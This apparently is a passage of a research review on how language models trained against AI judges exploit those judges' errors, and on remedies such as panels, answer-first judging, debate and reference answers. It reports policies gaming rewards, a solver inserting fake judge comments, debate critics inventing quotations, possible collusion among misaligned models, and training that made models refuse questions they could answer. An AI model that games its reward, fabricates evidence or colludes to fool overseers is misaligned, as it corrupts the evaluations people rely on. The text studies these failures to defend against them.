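The trained models did learn the form of answer their judges preferred. In all eight runs, training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions. When trained with the judge built on OLMo, Llama began answering one set of questions in full sentences and correctly answered about a third of those it had previously got wrong. Learning a judge's preferred form can therefore help a model even when it does not learn what the judge knows.

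### What the judge doubts about a kind of question

Among the 750 training questions from PopQA, one of the three question sets, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. To test the effect of these rejections, Yue and Vance wrote new questions asking for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama gave the correct capital for 187 of the former states. After training, it refused to answer 98 per cent of those 187 questions.

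Before training, all 32 of Llama's samples named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire. After training, Llama answered that question with "I don't know", though it still named the capital of Kazakhstan. Across the four judges tested at this setting, training made Llama refuse to name 89 to 98 per cent of the former-state capitals it could name before, but only 1 to 6 per cent of the present-day ones. The Qwen policy lost 53 to 82 per cent of its former-state capitals.

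Strictness accounts for some of this. When an answer key rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall rate of abstention, Llama still lost 50 per cent of the former-state capitals and Qwen 19 per cent. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance removed the judge from training. They copied the rejections of a judge built on Mistral into a fixed list, then edited only the entries for those twelve answers:

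| Answers rejected, out of 12 | Known former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and Llama's two runs with no rejections gave 9 and 54 per cent, so the exact values are uncertain. But every run with all twelve rejected lost more than every run with none. A more lenient list, copied from the Qwen judge, gave a clearer result. Over three runs with each version, Llama refused 5 per cent of the capitals when the list accepted the twelve answers and 90 per cent when it rejected them. Since nothing else had changed, the twelve verdicts caused the difference.

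The policies also differed more sharply between topics than their judges did. The OLMo judge rejected 84 per cent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day states. The Llama policies it trained refused to answer 89 per cent of questions about former states but only 5 per cent of those about present-day states.

Results were similar for a second category, questions of the form "In what country is X?". Llama policies trained with the judges' rewards refused to answer 83 per cent of the new questions that the original model had answered confidently and correctly. The figure was 42 per cent for policies trained with random rejections of similar strictness, and 3 per cent for those trained with the answer key.

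#### Why ordinary measurements miss the loss

Accuracy and abstention rates don't reveal the loss because the judge mostly changes which questions the policy refuses, rather than how many. Policies trained by the strict judges stopped answering most questions in one category, but across all the new questions they refused to give an answer they knew on 25.5 of every 100, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections.

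The loss can appear at a threshold that a sensible developer would choose. With the Qwen judge set to accept as many answers as the answer key does, Llama scored almost as well as it did at the default threshold and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused to name 42 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known. A developer would notice this only by counting refusals separately for each kind of question.

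Using several judges did not help, because they tended to reject the same right answers. On PopQA, when one of four judges from different developers rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five judges was better than its members at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when the vote was tightened to accept 35 per cent of answers, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the policies lost 85 to 95 per cent of the category. A looser vote would have rejected only two to four, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

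#### Suppressed answers and lost ones

The policies could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the first token of "I don't know" and similar replies, Llama gave the right capital for 95 per cent of the questions it had refused under the four strict judges, and Qwen for 90 per cent. Most of these answers were the same ones the models had given before training.

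Some other runs did lose knowledge. On NQ-open, another question set, the answer key marked more than a third of right answers wrong because their wording differed from the reference. These errors occurred across all kinds of question, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, those models got 4 per cent of questions right, down from 26 per cent before training.

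The policy takes over patterns in the judge's verdicts that it can recognise, but not isolated verdicts. A direct test found no clear difference between how much false rejections and false acceptances transfer. Without the KL penalty, between 22 and 94 per cent of answers to new questions changed, and accuracy halved in two Llama runs with a lenient judge.

It is unclear how much of this applies to longer answers or to training that doesn't reward abstaining. Yue and Vance prepared a test on open-ended requests, but it could not settle the question because the judges' false rejections on those requests were not concentrated in particular categories.

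### Three ways the reward can drift

In Yue and Vance's runs, a judge's verdict on a given answer stayed the same throughout training. The relation between reward and quality can nevertheless change, for three different reasons:

| What changes | Why the reward may stop meaning what it did | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, while the judge stays fixed | The policy's answers move to where the judge is less reliable | Falling agreement with outside checks in several experiments, but not in all |
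| The judge, along with the policy | The policy's habits alter the standard that scores them | Collapse in many self-training runs, with some stable exceptions |
| The predictor, when a developer replaces or retrains it | Other writers, including AI systems, produced the text it learned to predict | The growth of AI-written text, but not its effect on rewards |

### A fixed judge and a moving policy

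Gao and colleagues attributed falling quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that even unlimited data from the original policy would not remove this problem. A reward model that cannot represent human judgement exactly must make some errors, and fitting it to keep them small on the original answers may leave larger errors on later ones. An instructed judge is not fitted to such data, but it can also be unreliable on answers that become common as the policy is trained.

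The rising false-positive rates in Wang's experiments are one measurement of this drift. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) measured it for images. The generator contains a language model that can also assess images, and the reward was this model's logit for "Yes" when it was asked whether an image matched the prompt. Chen and Pan kept a frozen copy of this judge and compared its scores with those of three separate models trained on human preferences. The rank correlation fell from 0.76 near the start to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point.

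The images remained varied and typical of the original generator, but they matched their prompts less well. In one example, a white truck became a van. The score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what was requested, fell by 7.6 points. As with the wrong sums that Wang's judges accepted, the policy had learned to exploit the judge's errors on ordinary-looking outputs.

This decline is not inevitable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a calibrated judge scored a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy's answers as they changed during training. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. This is good evidence for that period because the researchers recorded the truth for all 25,600 samples. But some policies in the previous section needed 700 steps or more to find their most successful exploit.

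Updating the judge might keep it accurate, as long as the updates use outside evidence. *CoRe* (2026) did this for a video generator by continually retraining the reward model with real videos. With a fixed reward model, the scores of generated videos rose increasingly above those of real ones, but with retraining the gap stayed near zero. Retraining therefore stopped the scores from inflating, though the gap alone doesn't measure video quality.

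### A judge that changes with the policy

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a frozen reward model limits how far the policy can improve, so the judge should learn too. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote answers, judged them, and trained on its own preferences. Over three rounds, it became better at following instructions and at judging.

An update meant to improve the answers risks changing the judge too. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares a frozen judge with a continually updated one and hypothesizes that the updated one is unstable. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a related risk, that training a model to give one-token judgements can disturb the parameters it uses to write programs.

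To isolate the effect on the judge, Chen and Pan trained the same generator with either a frozen judge or one that shared the generator's changing parameters. The reward calculation sent no updates through the shared judge, so training did not directly push it towards leniency. It changed only as a side effect of training the generator. On a fixed set of good and bad images, the shared judge's chance of scoring a good image above a bad one fell from 81 to 63 per cent, while the frozen judge's stayed at 81.

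The loss on GenEval was also larger, at 9.4 points compared with 7.6. Freezing the judge removed the additional damage, but the policy could still exploit the judge's existing errors. Chen and Pan then tried retraining the frozen judge every 2,000 steps on new images it labelled itself. Agreement with the outside models recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

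#### When the model votes on its own answers

Much of the evidence on collapse comes from experiments with a simpler reward, in which the model answers a question several times and answers that match the current majority earn 1. This reward doesn't use a judge to predict what a person would say, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about verdict rewards. But they show what can happen when the reward depends on the policy's own answers.

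In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply just as the model's reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, and it received the maximum reward because its answers agreed perfectly.

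In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen2.5-3B model had to find how much sugar a solution needed. Its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, after deriving the correct formula. Both answers earned full reward because the final answer in every other sample was also 0.

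He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain how agreement reinforces itself. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best policy after one round with a KL penalty of weight β has:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent would rise to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent over three complete rounds. Real updates move only part of the way each round. The formula doesn't include correctness, so a wrong majority answer grows as fast as a right one.

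The calculation measures each round's penalty from the previous round's policy. A penalty towards the original model would cap the majority's odds at e^(1/β) times their starting value. But Shafayat and colleagues used a weight of β = 0.001, which puts the cap at e^1000, too high to matter in practice.

He et al. tested five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, mostly with a 1.7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3. Performance rose and then fell with all five. Rewarding probable answers made them very short, and rewarding low uncertainty led to repetition. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting, but even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

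The number of problems also mattered. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the effect to interactions between problems, since making the answers to one problem more uniform also affects the answers to others.

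Rewarding variety can delay or prevent collapse, but it does not add information about which answers are correct. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove for a simplified policy that encouraging all answers equally preserves their order, so it cannot overturn a wrong majority. In their language-model experiment, a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among 32 samples but made a single attempt less accurate.

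#### Taking the vote before training

Yue and Vance's self-graded models did not collapse. For each training question, they took 32 answers from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. They fixed the key before training, so later changes in the policy could not affect it.

Over 18 runs, the resulting models scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key, with an interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. They also kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. The method did worse for Qwen on TriviaQA, the third question set, where the model was often confidently wrong. Requiring 27 matching answers instead of 20 fixed this, but a developer would need some labelled questions to find that number.

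These runs differ from the collapsing ones in several ways, including shorter training, a stronger KL penalty and the option to abstain. In a more direct comparison, Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.

A changing standard can work if the changes are gradual. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a slowly updated copy of the policy supplied the labels, and training remained stable on two datasets where three other self-rewarding methods collapsed. Using a fixed copy instead produced almost no improvement.

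Results for models that judge their own answers are mixed too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), these models accepted more of their own answers without becoming more accurate. A study by He and colleagues found a better outcome on arithmetic puzzles, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The accuracy of the model's verdicts dipped around step 200 and then recovered, while its true performance kept rising.

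The judge in *J-Zero* (2026), which adapted along with the policy, improved from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent on RM-Bench. This is evidence that joint training need not damage a judge. But a fixed benchmark cannot show whether the judge stayed accurate on the policy's newest answers.

### A predictor trained on different text

A developer may keep the same instruction for years but replace the model that interprets it. The earlier comparison of Llama and Gemma reward models showed that the choice of predictor can change which values score highly. Even a new version of the same model will have learned from more recent text, and AI systems write a growing share of that text.

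*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web and a major source of training text. After correcting for the errors of AI-text detectors, it estimated that in August 2026, 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

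These are shares of pages, so the share of all words could be quite different. AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected sites but on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most central ones, and it was more common in English than in other languages. A developer's choice of pages therefore affects how much AI text a predictor is trained on. Pretraining collections certainly contain some. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) ran a detector on two of them, FineWeb and Nemotron, and found that the estimated probability of AI authorship was flat until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and rose sharply afterwards.

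This could change a verdict reward even if nobody's opinions change. Suppose people approve of a certain kind of answer in 40 per cent of the assessments they write, while AI systems approve of it in 80 per cent. If AI writes a quarter of the assessments in the training text, and nothing in the prompt indicates who is writing, an accurate base model will predict approval with probability 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. The question to the judge is the same, but its answer no longer estimates how often people would approve, which is still 40 per cent.

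Hubinger and colleagues raised a more serious version of this concern in 2023, warning that a predictor might reproduce the output of other AI systems, including malign ones, without its developers realising. Describing the assessor as human or giving the document an early date may not prevent this, because the predictor sees only text, and they point out that even details such as a page's web address can be false.

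Training on AI judges' verdicts could also create a feedback loop. It may spread the judges' preference for their own style, and if the resulting models then write much of the web, later base models will learn that style as part of how assessments are normally written. This need not be harmful, because current assistants avoid many popular misconceptions, and text they write could make a predictor's verdicts more accurate than the average person's.

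These studies track the text, not the rewards, so they measure neither the possible harm nor the possible benefit. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical base models on text with different shares of AI writing, then use them to judge the same behaviour. Tuned judges would be harder to compare, because their developers' later training could hide or increase the difference.

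## What makes the reward harder to exploit?

Many of the exploits described so far worked because a judge accepted wrong answers that looked right. Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* measured the extent of this problem when a model trains on its own verdicts, then tested several remedies on the resulting wrong answers. Adding judges helped little, but making the judge write its own answer first removed almost all the false acceptances when the judge could solve the problem.

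### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Zhou used tuned Qwen3 models and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The same model wrote four answers to each training problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers, one that the model had accepted and one that it had rejected. DPO makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

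Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low, by making it answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off, so that there would be many wrong answers to accept. On 1,319 test problems, the share of its own answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept the rest of the method the same, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

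A short calculation shows how large the gap can get. Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). Then:

pass rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting a from both sides gives:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The last term only makes the gap smaller, and f is at most 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. In one run, the judge ended up accepting 90.6 per cent of wrong answers and 96.5 per cent of correct ones. With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap is 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72, compared with a maximum of 0.80.

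| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8 billion parameters, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4 billion parameters, similar problems, with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion parameters, TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

A judge can't accept more than all of the answers, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy can't exceed one minus that accuracy. A policy that is usually right therefore leaves little room for false approval. But starting accuracy sets the limit only if training does not lower accuracy. In Wang's experiments, the weakest judge came to accept every answer while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02, producing a gap of 0.98 rather than the maximum of 0.67 implied by the starting accuracy.

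When Zhou repeated the training with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, exploitation occurred in only three of five runs, where approval rose without any gain in accuracy. Approval did not rise in the other two.

### Why adding judges helps so little

If three judges each accept half of all wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will accept a given wrong answer only one time in eight. Zhou combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. After the policy had trained against the Qwen judge alone, the panel still accepted 55 per cent of its wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65 per cent over three runs. In the run with the 55 per cent figure, the Llama judge alone accepted 57 per cent, so requiring the other two judges to agree ruled out few additional wrong answers.

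The mistakes were related because all three judges responded to how plausible an answer looked. If half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, then each judge accepts half of the wrong answers overall. But all three accept a plausible wrong answer 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), so the panel accepts about 37 per cent of all wrong answers, nearly three times the eighth expected if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel accepts 73 per cent. Zhou proves that other ways of counting the votes have the same weakness, as long as an extra vote in favour can never turn an acceptance into a rejection.

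Using the panel as the reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

How much a panel is worth depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel carries as much information as this number of independent votes:

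effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the actual panel and the independent one.

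Panels can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked online shopping labels with a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. This panel also had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it outperformed every member. Errors were more alike within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so a developer gains more from adding a new family than a new prompt. Both studies scored fixed sets of items, whereas a policy in training moves towards the answers that all the judges get wrong. Judges can also share doubts about right answers, as Yue and Vance found with their jury.

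### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then changed what the judge had to do before giving a verdict. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge on wrong answers from the trained policy:

| Procedure | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Score the answer | 0.89 |
| Solve the problem, then score the answer, which is visible throughout | 0.719 |
| Write down an answer, then accept only a match, with the policy's answer visible throughout | 0.012 |
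| Solve the problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accept only a match | 0.010 |

If a judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, as long as its answer doesn't depend on the policy's. The Qwen judge solved 93 per cent of them, so the limit is 0.07. When Zhou merely told the judge to solve each problem before scoring, its false-positive rate was ten times that. Either the policy's answer influenced the judge's calculation, or the judge didn't really do one.

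The order of the steps may be only part of the explanation. The judge that was told to recalculate had to return a short record containing a score within 256 tokens, which left little room for the calculation. The stricter procedure also replaced the judge's opinion with a comparison of two answers. A developer would need both changes anyway, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

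The improvement lasted when Zhou trained the policy on rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same. Yue and Vance's fixed answer key, built from the untrained model's majority answers, is similar in that the policy's later outputs cannot influence it.

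#### When the judge's own answer is wrong

By the same reasoning, having the judge answer first should fail when it cannot solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by generating 16 programs for each, picking the one the judge rated highest, and running hidden tests on it. When a judge with 8 billion parameters wrote its own solution first, the gap between approval and test results fell from 0.378 to 0.227. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

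Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness in a much more capable judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote 96 programs per run in rounds of eight, and the two with the highest scores served as the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from tests that the search could see and half from the judge. The table counts programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of hidden tests, in two runs each:

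| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals that touch or overlap | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading written durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the programs wrongly merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 3 to 4. The ordinary judge identified the faulty line, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. In the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations. Over the course of the search, the programs came to match that solution, and in one run they ended with exactly the same score as it on the hidden tests.

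Gozel also found a way to predict this by having the judge solve a few sample tasks and checking its solutions. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its perfect record there may have depended on happening to write a correct solution at the start of the run. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three attempts, and as an ordinary judge it accepted only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Testing both models cost less than 20 pence. Few developers seem to have the judge commit to an answer first, though. Gozel examined 24 ready-made judge configurations from widely used software packages and found none that do this. Nine of them have the judge reason step by step with the answer already in view.

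### Adding a critic

A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to check a specific objection to a proposed solution. In debate, a second model looks for such objections, and the judge reads them before deciding. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their policy was a tuned model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

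In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the policy first writes a solution to a difficult mathematics problem. The same network, with a different prompt, then criticises the solution. The judge reads both texts, without seeing the correct answer, and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training improves both roles at once, but only the solver's first answer is useful afterwards. The team's post about the work compares the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues a case whether or not it is true. The team accepts a misleading critic as long as the solver becomes more accurate.

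| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 per cent |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7 per cent |
| Correct answers | 77.3 per cent |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers, although this figure rests on a single run with correct answers. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. The solver had started adding fake comments from the judge or the critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who has no correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

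The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so exploitation would have come later even if debate itself had no effect. But slower training does not readily explain the higher peak.

#### How strong the judge has to be

The judge could solve about 66 per cent of the problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made its verdicts less reliable with or without a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought the weakened judge's accuracy almost back to that of the normal judge with a critique alone. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, so more debate seems to help most when the judge is weak.

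The transcripts were less encouraging because they showed the critic making up quotations from the solution, which often fooled the weakened judge. Critics exploited the normal judge as well until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without the limit, critics wrote at great length and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. But the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

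In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the judges without training any models. They paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles, and compared debate with letting the solver argue unopposed. A critique reduced the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just reporting them. In a post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they add that the judge must be above a certain level of ability. The paper tested only five pairings, so these conditions are plausible but not established.

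It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, this selection made the solutions less accurate, and adding a critique reversed the effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques as well made almost no difference. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn was no better than none. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions is much weaker optimisation than a long training run, which may be why a fixed critic was enough for Arcadia Alignment. Its experiments covered only 28 questions. Replies to the critique helped with programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

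### Giving the judge a reference answer

Another option is to have a stronger model write a good answer and let the judge compare. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this mainly on open-ended requests, where two good answers rarely match. Eleven open models had to pick the better of two answers, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with people:

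| What the judge received | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| A basic prompt | 72.3 per cent |
| An improved prompt | 73.7 per cent |
| Its own reference answer | 73.3 per cent |
| A reference answer by GPT-4o, with the same prompt | 74.0 per cent |
| A reference answer by GPT-4o, with instructions for using it | 79.1 per cent |

Having the judge write its own answer first raised its agreement by only one point over the basic prompt, far less than in Zhou's experiment. A judge can easily check whether two numbers match, but its own essay is little help in deciding which of two other essays is better. Giving it GPT-4o's answers instead helped little more until the prompt explained how to use them, such as by checking facts against them and marking down irrelevant additions. Weak judges gained the most. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters went from 60.1 to 77.5 per cent, while the 70-billion-parameter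 Llama 3.1 went from 85.2 to 85.9.

Shi and colleagues then used the method in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts for about $40 in total. The smaller Llama model first learned to imitate these references. It then judged its own new answers against them and trained on its preferences with DPO. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it scored 42.2 after imitation alone, 53.8 after judging itself without references, and 58.7 after judging itself with references. References from the weaker GPT-4o-mini still helped, raising the score from 41.7 to 58.3.

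Arena-Hard also relies on a language model's verdicts, and an earlier section described a policy that learned to fool a judge on that benchmark. The training was also short, a single pass over pairs of answers chosen in advance. The results are good evidence that references make a judge more accurate, but they don't show how well the reward would resist exploitation by a policy trained against it for hundreds of steps.

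### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Instead of improving the judge, a developer can lower the reward for answers on which it is likely to be unreliable. The KL penalty does this only indirectly, with the weak guarantees described earlier. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. Its predictions are good for text like its training data and poor for unusual text, so the size of its error indicates how unusual an answer is:

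adjusted score = reward − λ × squared prediction error

With λ = 1, an answer with a reward of 2.0 and a squared error of 2.5 scores −0.5, so it ranks below an answer with a reward of 1.2 and a squared error of 0.5, which scores 0.7.

The reward model in these experiments had a scoring output fitted to human preferences, and there was no reinforcement learning. A tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 512 answers to each problem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. The figures are the percentages of those answers that were correct:

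| Test | Reward alone | Reward and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The small network had seen only answers to GSM8K problems. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model completely and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. This result reflects how bad that reward model was as much as the value of the penalty. Some of the gain also seems to come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

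Such a penalty should work well against odd text but is less promising against convincing errors. The wrong answers that fooled the judges in Wang's and Zhou's experiments were short, tidy pieces of arithmetic that would probably have looked familiar. A policy trained with reinforcement learning might also find answers that satisfy both the reward model and the small network.

### Choosing between the remedies

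| Remedy | What it assumes | What it adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of judges | The judges make different mistakes | One more verdict per answer for each extra judge |
| Judge answers first | The judge can solve the task, and answers can be compared | One solution per problem, which can serve for every answer to it |
| Critic | The critic finds errors better than the judge does, and the judge can check them | A critique of every answer, slower training and limits on length |
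| Reference answers | A stronger model or an expert can do the task | One good answer per prompt |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Good answers resemble ordinary ones | A small network, and about as much computation again as the reward |

For problems with short answers that the judge can usually solve, having the judge answer before it grades takes little compute and has the best evidence behind it. Reference answers are the natural choice for open-ended requests that a stronger model already handles well. With either method, a developer can also measure exposure, as described earlier, to find trivial patterns that the policy might exploit.

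Far fewer methods work for tasks that neither people nor the judge can do. A judge that works out its own answer before grading would reject correct solutions and reward answers that repeat its own mistakes. Nobody could write reference answers. A panel of judges might agree on the same plausible error, and a penalty for unfamiliar answers could lower the reward for a correct but novel solution.

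Debate is the only one of these remedies meant for such tasks. It requires a critic that can reduce a flaw in the answer to something the judge can check. In the diamond example, a critic that knew what the predictor had inferred could object that there was a picture in front of the camera. A judge that saw only the video would need visible evidence, such as a shadow that didn't move. Otherwise it would have to trust the critic, and a critic rewarded for winning would make the same objection when the diamond was safe.

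Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. In its post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team warns that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. Even without collusion, training may not produce the behaviour that theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover–estimator debate, a version designed to stop a debater from winning with arguments too complicated to check. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

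Success is also hard to measure. The DeepMind team could tell that debate worked because it had the answers to its mathematics problems. For open-ended tasks, the team suggests training with small models and using a more powerful judge as a substitute for the truth. Liu and colleagues did much the same, using gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and the judge gave a top score to a policy that had refused to write the essay.

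## Does a good predictor of human judgement solve the problem of specifying goals?

If the remedies made a judge's verdicts as reliable as a sensible person's, a developer could get a score for any outcome the judge could understand. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how much of the AI safety problem this would solve.

The problem looked harder when people expected to write the goal down themselves. Soares warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would do what its programmers specified, which might match their intentions poorly. Soares wrote this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. Its writers often illustrated the danger with stories of servants who take orders literally. In an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a building,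 and a genie throws her out of it. In a talk, Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

### Barnett's case

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. GPT-4, a tuned model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, even when they worded their requests loosely. Barnett expected developers to soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use the answer as a "human value function". This would be a verdict reward applied to whole outcomes.

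A model might understand human values but be no use for specifying goals, because it could lie about those values or give no answer. Barnett claimed that GPT-4's judgements were legible, meaning that people could ask for them, read them and build them into another system. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the problem was completely solved. But he thought models would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, and he offered to bet on it.

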